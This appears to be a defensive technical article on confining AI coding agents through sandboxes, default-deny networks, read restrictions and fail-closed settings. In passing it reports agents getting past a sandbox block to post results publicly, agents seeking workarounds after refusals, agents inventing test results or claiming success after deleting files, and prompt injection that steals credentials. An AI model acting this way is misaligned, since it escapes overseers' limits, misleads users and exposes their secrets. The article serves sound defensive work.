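# Sandboxing autonomous coding and browsing agents: isolation, default-deny networks, short-lived credentials, masked data and replayable logs

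## Why an agent's behaviour is treated as untrusted

An AI coding agent is a language model that works on software by calling tools, including a shell (the program that runs typed commands), a file editor and often a web browser. The model issues a tool call, a program called the harness runs it and returns the output, and the model issues the next call, with nobody approving each step. A browsing agent works the same way but mainly uses a browser to read pages, click and fill in forms. These agents have spread quickly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a Stack Overflow survey in which 31% of developers used them in 2025, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 that put the share at 59%.

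Developers can confine a coding or browsing agent in a sandbox, an environment that limits its access to files, processes and the network. These limits are enforced from outside the agent, so they hold whether or not the model follows them. How tight they should be depends on what developers assume about the agent's behaviour. The safest assumption is that any command it issues may be wrong or hostile. This caution applies even to an agent that mostly does what its user asked, because routine work gives it a good deal of power.

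### An ordinary job and what it needs

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in a repository (a project's files and their history). The agent runs the tests and traces the failure to an outdated dependency, an external library that the project uses. It downloads the newer version from a public package registry. Some functions have new names in that version, so the agent opens the library's migration guide in a browser, updates the project's code to match and reruns the tests. Then it uploads the result to the code-hosting site GitHub as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reviews before it joins the main code.

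| The job needs | In order to | The same access also allows |
|---|---|---|
| Code execution | run the tests and the library's install script | deleting files, or running whatever an attacker put in that script |
| Network access | fetch the library and read the guide | sending files to any machine within reach |
| Credentials | upload the fix and open the pull request | deleting other people's work, reading other private repositories |
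| Data | reproduce the failure | leaking or corrupting source code, settings or customer records |
| A way to hand back work | deliver the fix | slipping a flaw into code that colleagues will run |

An agent needs every capability in the table to do its job. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) labels each advantage of a coding agent "BENEFIT/RISK": it acts, continues on its own, looks things up and installs what it lacks. The paper also notes that an agent on a personal laptop has the same access as the laptop's owner, which usually extends far beyond one repository.

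### Where the harm comes from

In a prompt injection attack, an agent follows instructions hidden in text it reads, such as a web page or a bug report. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that this works because the user's request and the web page reach the model as a single sequence of text, and the model cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from those it should not. Willison, a software developer, named the attack after SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. One case in his *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* closely resembles the job above. In 2025 the security firm PromptArmor showed that an integration guide with instructions in one-pixel type could make the agent in Google's Antigravity coding tool collect credentials and code from the user's workspace and send them out by browsing to a malicious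 site.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with 72 injection scenarios and ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models running under auto mode, which automatically checks each action. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded in the comparable mode of OpenAI's Codex, and 19.03% in Codex's Full Access mode. But the attacks were tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and an attacker who tunes against the actual target would probably do better. Even if every run were independent, a true success rate of about 0.4% could still produce no successes in 720 attempts.

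In public reports, agents cause damage through their own mistakes more often than by following injected instructions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. The model took a wrong action in 130 of them and followed injected instructions in 21. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and instead deleted the user's home directory, which is what "~" means in a shell. Another, told to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project's code. Where the outcome was clear, 40% of the cases ended in permanent loss of some or all of what the agent had damaged. People post such reports when something dramatic has happened, so the collection can't be used to estimate a rate per session. It probably also undercounts injection, since people may never find out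 that their data was stolen.

A model can also understand its task and still work around a restriction to complete it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work alone for very long periods. It often kept trying when it hit a sandbox limit, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. In an internal evaluation, it was told to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it got past the sandbox's block on outside access and posted them publicly on GitHub. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured such behaviour. The company paused internal access and restored it in limited form only after building new evaluations from the failures and adding a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it. Milder versions of this behaviour are routine. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software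 practitioners make permission decisions, reports that agents are designed to look for an alternative path after a refusal.

In practice, the causes are hard to tell apart. In OpenAI's case, the model was working on a public benchmark whose instructions were to submit through GitHub, and it followed those over the user's. One could call that an innocent prompt injection, a mistake about whose rules applied, or persistence past a limit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* similarly sorts dangerous actions into overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model with a goal of its own (which Anthropic, at the time of its Sonnet 4.6 model, had not seen in practice). Its defence against all four is to block the action. Assuming the worst is practical because a command that uploads a secret does the same damage whatever led to it, and a barrier that works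 only against malice, or only against mistakes, would depend on a correct guess about the cause.

### Principles from the 1970s

The problem of running untrusted programs is much older than language models. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives data to a service, meaning a program that somebody else owns, and wants to be sure that the service passes none of it to anyone else. A service that does bad work at least leaves evidence in its wrong output, but one that leaks data generally leaves no sign that anything happened. The same holds for an agent, which can copy a key without leaving the kind of visible evidence that a broken test provides.

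Lampson listed ways a service can leak its customer's data. It can write the data to a file that the service's owner collects later, send it to another program, or encode it in the bill. It can even vary its load on the machine so that an accomplice program can read the data from the resulting slowdowns. He sorted these routes into storage, legitimate channels (the bill) and covert channels, which nobody intended to carry information at all. Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would close every route, but Lampson called this rule "quite impractical" and proposed weaker ones. If a confined program calls another program that is not trusted, that program must be confined too. The customer, not the service, must also determine what goes into the legitimate and covert channels. Where enforcing that is too burdensome, one can instead limit how much data a covert channel carries.

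These rules fit the example job fairly well. The library's install script has to run under the agent's limits, and so does anything the script starts. The pull request corresponds to the service's bill in Lampson's paper, because the job cannot do without it and a program could hide a stolen key in its title. An agent is harder to confine than Lampson's service because it cannot do its work without access to the outside world.

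Lampson dealt only with leaks. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) also covered unauthorised changes to data and denial of its use, and set out eight design principles. The best known is least privilege, under which every program should run with only the privileges its job requires. In the example job, the agent would get a credential that works for only one repository, and probably only one branch.

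The principle of fail-safe defaults holds that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. If someone forgets to permit something necessary, the work stops and the mistake is soon noticed. When access is allowed by default, a forgotten prohibition may go unnoticed until it has caused harm. Engineers now call a rule set that refuses by default default-deny, and its explicit list of exceptions an allowlist.

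Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the coding agent's harness failed to do this. It applied its rules to its own tools for reading and writing files but not to the shell, so the agent could still reach the same files with an ordinary command.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares the model to an untrusted user and the harness to the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls what each request can access. A prompt telling the model to leave certain files alone is then just advice, because only the model interprets it and later text can override it. The researchers tested four general-purpose assistants, a class with looser controls than most coding agents. All four enforced file permissions at the same privilege level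 as the code handling incoming text, so an attacker who subverts that code is well placed to subvert the permission checks too.

### The lethal trifecta

Some privileges are dangerous in combination, and the principle of least privilege does not identify which ones. For data theft, Willison names three conditions, which he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker who controls the content can have the agent fetch the data and send it out. Willison's example is GitHub's official connector for agents, which had all three in one tool. It could read private repositories, read public issues that an attacker could write, and open pull requests that exposed the private data.

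The example job also has all three. The repository is private, and the migration guide and the new library come from strangers. Data can leave through the browser, the connection to the registry or the pull request. Even loading an image can leak data, because the address the agent requests can contain the stolen text.

Removing any one of the three stops this kind of theft. Willison argues that filtering the untrusted content for suspicious instructions does not. Vendors advertise filters that catch 95% of attacks, but he calls that a failing grade in web security, where an attacker can rephrase and try again. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) points out that a single sandbox cannot separate the three, because one legitimate step often needs them all. It proposes splitting the task into separately confined stages, so that the stage that reads untrusted text has no network access and the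 stage with network access never sees that text. In the example job, another program would have to download the guide first and pass it to the stage that reads it.

Willison's trifecta tests only for data theft. The agent that deleted a home directory needed neither an attacker nor a network connection, so a design that passes the test can still let an agent destroy a week's work.

### Why approving each command is a weak safeguard

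An alternative is to ask the user before each command, as the first coding agents did. Vyskočil and colleagues grant that this is effective if the user checks every one. But it removes most of what makes an agent useful, and they expect most developers to choose "allow all" sooner or later. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes an intermediate state, approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" all day might stop looking closely at what they approve.

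Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That alone proves little, since most prompts probably concern harmless commands. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which the organisers replaced one of each tester's prompts with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these numbers to support auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers worked in a mock environment with nothing of their own at stake. Developers guarding their own machines may well do better, but they would have to refuse far more dangerous commands for permission prompts to be an adequate safeguard.

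Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, so general carelessness does not seem to be the explanation. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions this way more often than those who did not. The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported, but they give little support to the idea that warning people will fix the problem.

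Even a fully alert user may have too little information to judge an approval prompt. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks to build a project with a malicious dependency. The prompt shows a routine build command, but it cannot show that the dependency's script will read the user's SSH key, a credential for logging in to other machines. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. In long tasks, each step can also look acceptable while the full sequence produces a result nobody would have approved, a problem OpenAI encountered with its persistent model.

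Human judgement remains useful. Anthropic concedes that its automated check is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, since an early version let through 17% of a small set of 52 real overeager actions. It still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. But people can judge only a few serious questions a day, and a sandbox reduces the number they face.

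The usual evidence for that comes from Anthropic, which said when it announced a sandbox for Claude Code in October 2025 that the sandbox had cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. The sandbox lets commands change files only in the current working directory and connect only to approved hosts. Commands within those limits run without a prompt, and the user is notified only when a command tries to exceed them.

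Anthropic gave no sample size, period or method for this figure, and its own staff may not work like other developers. The figure also measures interruptions, not harm, so it doesn't show whether the sandbox stopped any bad commands or whether people read the remaining 16 prompts more carefully than they had read the 100. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* adds that automatic approval inside a sandbox is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly. A poorly fitted sandbox can also bring back the fatigue. In some of the 41 reports in which Zhong and colleagues blame a poor fit, the sandbox blocked ordinary builds and test runs. Harnesses then offer to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox, and after enough of those offers users turn the sandbox off.

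### The trust model

If neither the model's good behaviour nor the user's attention can be relied on, security has to depend on the sandbox boundary. Vyskočil and colleagues distrust the model, any instructions injected through the data it reads, and the code it produces. They trust the host machine, its kernel, the isolation layer and the safeguards running outside the container. Wang and Zheng make nearly the same division, but also trust the program in which the agent runs. That is reasonable if the program is outside the sandbox, but an agent with a shell may be able to alter a program inside it, in which case it is safer to trust nothing inside the sandbox. A kernel flaw would defeat both schemes, and both papers put it out of scope.

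Everything inside the sandbox is untrusted, including what the agent reports about itself. In the reports Zhong and colleagues collected where the agent's reaction was clear, it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases and made false claims, such as invented test results, in another 11%. One agent announced that no problems had occurred right after erasing a file. This need not involve deceit, since an agent that misunderstands what its command did will also describe it wrongly. Anthropic's automated check similarly receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of the agent's prose, so as to "judge what the agent did, not what the agent said". When Anthropic added the prose and the tools' output back, the check performed worse on overeager actions.

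When the agent in the example job writes "all tests pass" in its pull request, that is only a claim. The same is true of the test log and the list of sites visited if a program inside the sandbox wrote them. To check whether the tests pass, a reviewer has to rerun them somewhere the agent could not reach.

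## Confining the code an agent runs

A program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, to open a file, start another program or contact another machine. Sandboxes rely on the kernel's ability to deny these requests. The agent can write any code, but what that code does outside its own memory depends on software the agent does not control.

### One command from request to exit

Suppose the agent in the example job is OpenAI's Codex, running on a Linux laptop. To rerun the JavaScript project's tests, the model issues a tool call containing `npm test`. The harness first looks up the sandbox policy. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a short list of policy options in the Codex code, including read-only and workspace-write. Under workspace-write, the usual choice, commands can change files only in the project directory and temporary directories.

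Codex starts the test program through bubblewrap, a small open-source tool that builds a restricted view of the computer and launches a program inside it. In OpenAI's code, bubblewrap mounts the entire file system as read-only, makes the project directory writable, and then makes a few folders within it, such as `.git`, read-only again. Before the test program starts, OpenAI's helper program also sets a flag that prevents it from gaining extra privileges and loads a filter that blocks network calls.

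From this point the kernel does the checking. It lets the test program open a source file and write a results file to the project directory. If the program tries to change `~/.bashrc`, a file of commands run whenever a shell starts, the kernel returns an error because that part of the file system is read-only. A connection to an outside server fails at the filter. The test runner may start dozens of other programs, and they all inherit the same limits. None of these checks depends on the command's name, so they still apply if `npm test` secretly runs something else.

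When the program exits, the harness passes its exit code and printed output to the model. The restricted view disappears when its last process ends, but changes to the project directory remain.

### What the operating system checks

Bubblewrap relies on namespaces, a Linux feature that gives a group of processes its own version of some part of the system. A mount namespace gives a command a different file tree from the rest of the computer. A process namespace hides other running programs, and a network namespace starts with no connection to the outside. A user namespace lets someone set all this up without administrator rights, but it also lets ordinary programs reach kernel code that was once reserved for administrators. By default, Ubuntu 24.04 and later block bubblewrap from creating user namespaces, so Anthropic tells Claude Code users on those systems to add an exception.

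Landlock, another Linux feature, restricts file access without changing the file tree. A program declares which directories it and its descendants may use, and the kernel enforces those limits for as long as they run. Newer versions can also restrict network ports and some kinds of communication between programs. But a Landlock rule applies to a directory and everything below it, which makes exceptions awkward, such as a read-only `.git` folder inside a writable project. In November 2025, Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, found that Codex used Landlock to restrict files on Linux. OpenAI has since moved to bubblewrap, partly to preserve such exceptions, and keeps Landlock as a fallback for simpler policies.

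Seccomp filters system calls. It can block all network calls, for example, or obscure calls that ordinary programs never need. The filter can check only a call's number and raw arguments. A program passes a file name to the kernel as a memory address, and the filter cannot read what is stored there, so it can't distinguish a request to open `notes.txt` from a request to open a private key. Sandboxes therefore combine seccomp with namespaces or Landlock.

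On a Mac, the equivalent is Seatbelt, which is built in. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes how Codex runs each command under a Seatbelt profile that matches the chosen mode. The profile lists what the command may do, and the kernel enforces it.

All these mechanisms can be undermined by programs outside the sandbox that accept commands from inside it. On a Mac, one application can control another through messages called Apple Events. Anthropic blocks them by default because a sandboxed command could otherwise launch an unsandboxed application to do its work. On Linux, access to the control socket of Docker, the most widely used container software, gives access to the whole machine, because Docker will start a container with any of the machine's files inside it.

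### Decisions that depend on the moment

Some rules can't be fixed before a command starts. For example, a single command may install a dependency, which needs the network, and then run tests that don't. Sandlock, a tool by Wang and Zheng, handles such cases with a supervisor, a program outside the sandbox that receives selected system calls and decides how to handle each one. The command cannot start until the supervisor is attached. The kernel enforces fixed rules, such as which directories are writable, through Landlock and seccomp, without involving the supervisor.

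This kind of supervision has a well-known flaw. A program with two threads can request a connection to a harmless address, wait for approval and then overwrite the address before the kernel reads it. Wang and Zheng avoid this by having the supervisor copy the address, check the copy and use it to make the connection itself. When a program asks to start another, the supervisor freezes every process that could alter the arguments while it reads them. If it cannot freeze those processes, it refuses the request.

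The supervisor can also tighten the rules partway through, for example by cutting off the network once the tests begin. Wang and Zheng warn against restricting programs by name. A rule that blocks the download tool `curl` does not stop a renamed copy.

Sandlock enforced its policy in all ten checks of the finished tool, which included reading a file outside the permitted directories, connecting to an unlisted host and starting too many processes. This is decent evidence that the rules work as written, but little evidence of how they would hold up against a determined attacker, since none of the checks was an attempt to break out. Sandlock has about 7,000 lines of code, and a mistake in the supervisor would matter as much as one in the policy.

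### Containers, gVisor and micro-VMs

A container packages a program with the files it needs and runs it using namespaces, resource limits and usually a seccomp filter. It uses the host's kernel, although it can look like a separate computer. An attacker who can trigger a kernel bug through a permitted system call may take over the host, including the developer's keys and every other container on it. Programs sandboxed with bubblewrap, Landlock or Seatbelt also use the host's kernel, so they carry the same risk.

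Google's gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the agent's code and the host's kernel. It handles most system calls itself and makes far fewer requests to the host's kernel, so an attacker can reach fewer of that kernel's bugs. An attacker who exploits a bug in gVisor gets control of one heavily restricted process on the host and needs another bug to go further. Because gVisor reimplements Linux, some software behaves differently under it. System calls also take longer, which Wang and Zheng consider a drawback for build tools because they make so many.

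A micro-VM is a small virtual machine that has its own complete kernel and starts fast enough to be created for a single job. Amazon developed Firecracker, the best-known program for running micro-VMs, and uses it to run customers' code in its Lambda and Fargate cloud services. An attacker who exploits a bug in the guest's kernel gains control of only the guest. To reach the host, they need a flaw in the program that runs the virtual machine and emulates its disk and network card, or in the part of the host kernel that supports virtualisation.

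| Mechanism | Shared with the host | What a kernel bug exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Bubblewrap, Landlock, seccomp, Seatbelt | the kernel, and whatever files the rules permit | the whole machine |
| Container | the kernel, and any shared directories | the whole machine, including other containers |
| gVisor | the kernel, but only through a narrow set of calls | in gVisor's own kernel, one restricted process; in the host's, the whole machine |
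| Firecracker micro-VM | the hardware, the kernel's virtualisation code and any shared directories | in the guest's kernel, the virtual machine only |

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) applies the micro-VM approach to coding agents on a Mac. It starts a new virtual machine for each session, using Apple's virtualisation software, a stripped-down Linux kernel and a copy of Ubuntu. It shares the current directory with the virtual machine, where a small program handles mounting and communicates with the host. Because the agent runs entirely inside a Linux machine, which cannot test native Mac applications, SideKernel suits web and server projects but not native Mac development.

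Prasakis accepts the common view that micro-VMs isolate better than containers, but is more cautious about comparing them with Seatbelt, which shares the host's kernel as containers do but enforces a detailed policy there. Whether a micro-VM or Seatbelt protects better depends on the attack. A micro-VM is better against kernel bugs, but if the agent deletes a shared project directory, the files are lost with either.

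Capable models have also found flaws in virtual machines under test, so this layer cannot stand alone.

### What isolation costs

Wang and Zheng timed Sandlock on a laptop-class computer with an AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor, 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18. They ran `/bin/echo`, which prints its input and exits, 20 times and took the median. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds. Docker's total run time was roughly a quarter of a second, 44 times Sandlock's. They also give approximate start-up times of 30 milliseconds for bubblewrap, 100 for Firecracker and 200 for gVisor, but do not explain how they obtained them, so the figures are useful only as a rough ranking.

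Agents run many short commands, sometimes dozens in a minute, so start-up delays can add up. Starting forty new containers a minute, at a quarter of a second each, would take about ten seconds of that minute. But few people would start a new container for every command. A developer can start one container or virtual machine at the beginning of a session and run every command inside it, which incurs the delay only once. The commands are then no longer isolated from each other, so a malicious install script can tamper with the tests that run after it. Sandlock's speed is most useful to someone who wants different limits for each command.

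A test with Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, measured how much sandboxing slows a program once it is running. The test sent 100,000 requests from 50 simultaneous clients. Sandlock handled about 75,200 write requests a second, compared with 75,500 without a sandbox, a difference within the normal variation between runs. Docker handled about 76% of the unsandboxed rate, and its slowest 1% of requests took around three times as long.

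Redis mostly answers small network requests, whereas a coding agent's builds and tests mostly open files and start programs. The Redis test also used Sandlock's default fixed rules. When the supervisor has to approve each message, the median time for a small exchange rises from 20 to 55 microseconds, compared with 19 for Docker. The extra 35 microseconds is negligible on a language model call that takes seconds, but it would add about half a minute to a test suite that sends a local database a million queries. The paper gives no comparable figure for builds with the supervisor intercepting every file operation, which is probably the one developers would most like to know.

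### Which files a command can read and change

File rules for an agent usually start by making the workspace writable and everything else read-only. This prevents accidents such as an agent deleting its user's home directory. It also stops a command from adding code to a shell start-up file that would later run with the user's full access.

A writable workspace needs exceptions for the same reason. Git can run scripts called hooks when a developer commits a change, and it keeps them in the project's `.git` folder. If a sandboxed command could write a hook, that hook would run outside the sandbox the next time the developer committed. Codex makes the whole `.git` folder read-only, along with the folders for its own settings. Claude Code protects the hooks and settings but lets commands write to most of the rest of `.git`, so that the agent can still commit. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox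 also deletes certain files that appear at the top of the project while a command is running, because they could make Git treat the project directory as a repository's internal folder and read its settings from there.

Write limits don't stop code from reading secrets. Suppose the new library in the example job has a malicious install script that reads `~/.ssh/id_ed25519`, where many developers keep their SSH key. If the policy makes everything outside the workspace read-only, the kernel allows the script to read the key.

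Blocking the network makes the theft harder but does not prevent it. The script can copy the key into a workspace file disguised as test data, which the agent may then include in the pull request. The script can also print the key, in which case the harness passes the output to the model, and so to the company that runs it. As Anthropic points out, a sandbox does not change what Claude Code sends to the model provider.

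The remedy is to restrict reading too. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes Codex rules that can block reads of a fixed location such as `~/.ssh`, or of every file whose name matches a pattern such as `**/*.env`, which covers the files where many projects keep passwords. More specific rules override broader ones, so the workspace can stay writable while the password files inside it are unreadable. On Linux and Windows, Codex searches for matching files before the sandbox starts, and a setting limits how many folders deep it looks, so a matching file below that depth could stay readable.

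A list of hidden files works only if it includes every sensitive file. It is safer to start with nothing readable, following the principle of fail-safe defaults. For its restricted-read policies, OpenAI's code has bubblewrap start from an empty temporary file system and add only selected directories, so a key in an unexpected place is absent from the sandbox. Claude Code users can get a similar result by blocking their home directory and reopening only the project. Neither method covers secrets stored outside files. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that sandboxed commands inherit environment variables, the named settings that a shell passes to every program it starts, and these often contain credentials.

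### Temporary disks

Anything a command writes outside the workspace should normally be deleted when the job ends. Otherwise a malicious package installed during one task can still be there during the next, when the agent is working with different data. Sandlock also protects the project's own files by offering a copy-on-write workspace, which stores changes separately from the originals. When the command exits, the developer can merge the changes, discard them or keep them for inspection. This works only for changes to files, so discarding them doesn't undo an email the command has sent or restore a remote branch it has deleted.

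Each SideKernel session starts from a fresh virtual machine. To avoid reinstalling the same tools every time, Prasakis added a `save` command that preserves installed packages and settings for all later sessions. A malicious package would be preserved too. Prasakis describes approval prompts for bringing in outside files and for reopening the network but mentions none for `save`, which runs inside the sandbox. It would be better to build the saved image from a known list of packages, and never from a session in which an agent has been working.

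### Limits on resources and time

An agent can also do harm by using up the machine's resources. A faulty script may start copies of itself until the computer stops responding, or fill the memory. The standard Linux defence is control groups, or cgroups, which let the kernel cap the memory, processor time and number of processes for a group of programs.

Sandlock does not use cgroups because they usually require administrator rights. Instead, its supervisor counts processes, adds up the memory that programs request, and slows down a busy program by repeatedly pausing it. Wang and Zheng consider this adequate for accidental overuse, but they recommend cgroups against a program that deliberately tries to exhaust the machine's resources, because the supervisor does not count some kinds of memory growth.

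Stopping a command that hangs takes a timer outside the sandbox that measures real time. Processor limits do not catch it, because a waiting program uses almost no processor time. When the timer runs out, it must end more than the command the agent started, since that command may have left other programs running in the background. With a process namespace, the kernel kills everything inside as soon as the namespace's first process ends. Removing a virtual machine also stops everything running inside it.

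### Shutting down in the right order

The sandbox should close the network before it stops a program. Linux normally stops a program by sending it a signal, which the program can catch to save its work before exiting. A hostile program could use those few seconds to send out any data it has collected. Closing the network must also cut connections that are already open. A stricter Landlock rule would leave them working, because Landlock checks a connection only when a program makes it.

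Next, the controller (the program that manages the sandbox from outside) stops all the processes. It waits until then to copy out the finished work and any logs, because a running process could change a file between the check and the copy. It deletes the temporary disk last, once nobody needs it to investigate a failure. If any step fails, the sandbox should stay disconnected.

The cloud version of OpenAI's Codex uses a related sequence at the start of a job. A setup phase with network access installs the project's dependencies. Codex then removes the secrets configured for the environment and starts the agent phase, which is offline by default. An install script can still misbehave during setup, but at that point the agent has not read any text that could mislead it.

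### What three products do by default

Most developers keep their tool's default settings, so the defaults matter more than the strongest configuration the tool supports. The table compares Codex and Claude Code, both running on a developer's own computer, with Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in micro-VMs. It draws on the companies' documentation, with Claude Code's dating from October 2026. The most recent Codex page, from September, still lists workspace-write with approval on request as OpenAI's default.

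| | Codex | Claude Code | Docker Sandboxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | yes | no, the user turns it on | yes |
| Inside the sandbox | commands the agent runs | shell commands only | the whole agent |
| Writable on the host | the workspace and temporary directories, with some protected folders | the working directory and a temporary directory, with some protected files | the workspace, including Git hooks |
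| Readable on the host | nearly everything | nearly everything, including credential files | the workspace |
| If the sandbox cannot start | a warning; some systems refuse the command | commands run without a sandbox | not documented |

Docker's *Default security posture* describes the strongest separation from the rest of the computer. The agent has administrator rights inside its virtual machine and can install software there, but it cannot see the host's files outside the workspace. It also has its own copy of Docker. In Claude Code's sandbox, `docker` does not work, and the suggested workaround is to run selected Docker commands outside the sandbox. Anthropic warns that this can undo the protection. For example, Docker Compose reads its instructions from a project file, which Claude can edit before running the command with the user's full access.

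Docker Sandboxes is more permissive in other respects. The agent can change Git hooks and build scripts in the workspace, and these changes appear on the host immediately. If the developer then runs one of those scripts outside the micro-VM, the micro-VM offers no protection. Packages also stay in the micro-VM through restarts, until the user removes the sandbox.

Claude Code's sandbox confines shell commands, but not the tools Claude uses to read and edit files, hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically), or local connectors to other services. A sandbox rule that hides a file from shell commands therefore doesn't stop Claude's Read tool from opening it, which requires a separate permission rule to block. Running all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine confines these parts together.

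### When the sandbox fails to start

By default, Claude Code's sandbox fails open (work continues when the sandbox is unavailable) rather than closed (work stops). If a required program is missing or the platform does not support the sandbox, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation said that Claude Code shows a warning first. The October version does not mention a warning, though that may only reflect a rewrite.

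Suppose a developer who uses the sandbox moves to a new Linux laptop. The settings she copied over still show the sandbox as enabled, but bubblewrap is not installed. When she asks Claude Code to fix the failing test, the malicious install script runs with her full access. It can read her SSH key and send it to any machine on the internet, and it can rewrite her shell's start-up file so that it runs again the next time she opens a shell.

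Permission prompts may give her some protection. Claude Code skips them only for commands that run in the sandbox, so they should reappear when the sandbox is missing. But the prompt would be for an ordinary install command, which most people would approve, and an existing rule that allows the command would remove the prompt. In an unattended job with permissions bypassed, there would be no prompt and nobody to see a warning.

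The `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` setting makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox is unavailable, instead of running without it. The argument for leaving it off by default is that a missing package would otherwise stop people from working, and many of them would respond by turning off the sandbox altogether. That concern is reasonable for beginners, but the default is a poor choice for an organisation that relies on the sandbox, and Anthropic recommends the stricter setting there.

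Even when the sandbox works, Claude can ask to rerun a failed command outside it. Usually a person or an automatic check has to agree, but a rule that allows a command such as `curl` also approves the unsandboxed retry without a prompt. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false turns off these retries. Until version 2.1.285, a project's own settings could turn them back on even if the user had forbidden them, so an untrusted repository could loosen its own sandbox.

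Codex handles a missing dependency better, because it uses its own copy of bubblewrap if none is installed. OpenAI's *Sandbox* mentions a warning when the system does not allow that copy to create namespaces, but does not state whether commands then run. They should fail, because Codex starts them through bubblewrap, but a team that depends on this ought to test it. On WSL1, an old version of Microsoft's system for running Linux programs on Windows, Codex explicitly rejects these commands.

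Sandlock is the strictest of these tools. It requires a version of Landlock that arrived with Linux 6.12 and will not run on older kernels. Wang and Zheng could have supported more computers by silently dropping the newer protections, but users would then have had no reliable way to know which rules were in force.

### How many developers use a sandbox

Before building SideKernel, Prasakis surveyed 80 people, of whom 68 used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38%) ran their agents in an isolated environment, 7 had stopped doing so, and 35 had never tried. Of the 35 who had never tried, 21 said this was because they had never considered it.

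The true share among developers could be quite different, because Prasakis recruited people through his own professional network, a start-up community in Zurich and a university course, and a third of the agent users worked in security. He expects adoption elsewhere to be lower, which seems likely given this sample, and treats the results as an informal signal.

The answers also depend on what people count as a sandbox. Seven of the 35 who had "never" used one said one reason was that their agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient. If all seven really used it, the share of sandbox users would rise to 49%. But 59 of the 68 agent users used Claude Code, where the sandbox is off unless the user turns it on, so some of the seven may have been relying on protection they didn't have.

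Of the 33 people who had used a sandbox, only four called it slow. Eight had trouble with setting up their tools and logins again, eight with networking and seven with sharing files. Prasakis designed SideKernel around those problems and compared it with four similar products in 23 feature tests, such as whether a user can paste an image into the agent's session or keep installed packages after a restart. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and the other three passed 12.

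The tie with Docker Sandboxes is not strong evidence about the two products' relative quality, because Prasakis chose the tests, built SideKernel and did the scoring. The tests also measure convenience. SideKernel has had no formal security review, and he wrote it with help from Claude, one of the agents it is supposed to contain. Convenience still has some bearing on security, because a sandbox only protects people who keep using it. Six of the seven people who had stopped using one said the security benefit was not worth the effort.

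## Default-deny networks for code execution

A malicious install script can read the project's source code and any password or key in it, but an attacker can't use them until they reach a machine the attacker controls, and most routes out of a sandbox use the network. Outside communication is also usually the easiest part of Willison's lethal trifecta to remove. The agent in the example job needs the private repository and has to read a stranger's library, but it needs to contact very few machines. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a reference design for running agents on Kubernetes (software that manages containers across many computers), describes network policy as the most direct way to break the combination.

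The safest sandbox is offline, and many tasks can run in one. The example job has to download a library, so it needs a default-deny network with a short allowlist. Setting this up means removing the sandbox's direct network access and giving it a single channel to an egress proxy, a program outside the sandbox that allows or blocks each connection.

### Removing every route but one

Most developer tools can send their requests through a proxy, whose address they read from an environment variable such as `HTTPS_PROXY`. But a malicious script can ignore the variable and connect directly, so something outside the script's control must block direct connections.

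On Linux, an empty network namespace cuts off all network access, including to the proxy, so the sandbox needs a bridge to it. In *Aegis OS* (2026), a runtime for coding agents, a small program inside the namespace listens at the address tools use for the proxy. It forwards their traffic through a Unix socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. Each agent's sandbox can see the sockets of others, so every connection must present its own sandbox's random token. Without this check, an agent could use another agent's network permissions.

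Winninger (2026), in *Steerability via constraints*, keeps the virtual machine's network card and relies on the host's firewall. The firewall lets the virtual machine reach the proxy but drops its traffic to other machines. This works with ordinary virtual machine software, but firewall rules can interfere with each other. One of Winninger's rules blocked all private addresses, including the proxy's, so it needed an exception.

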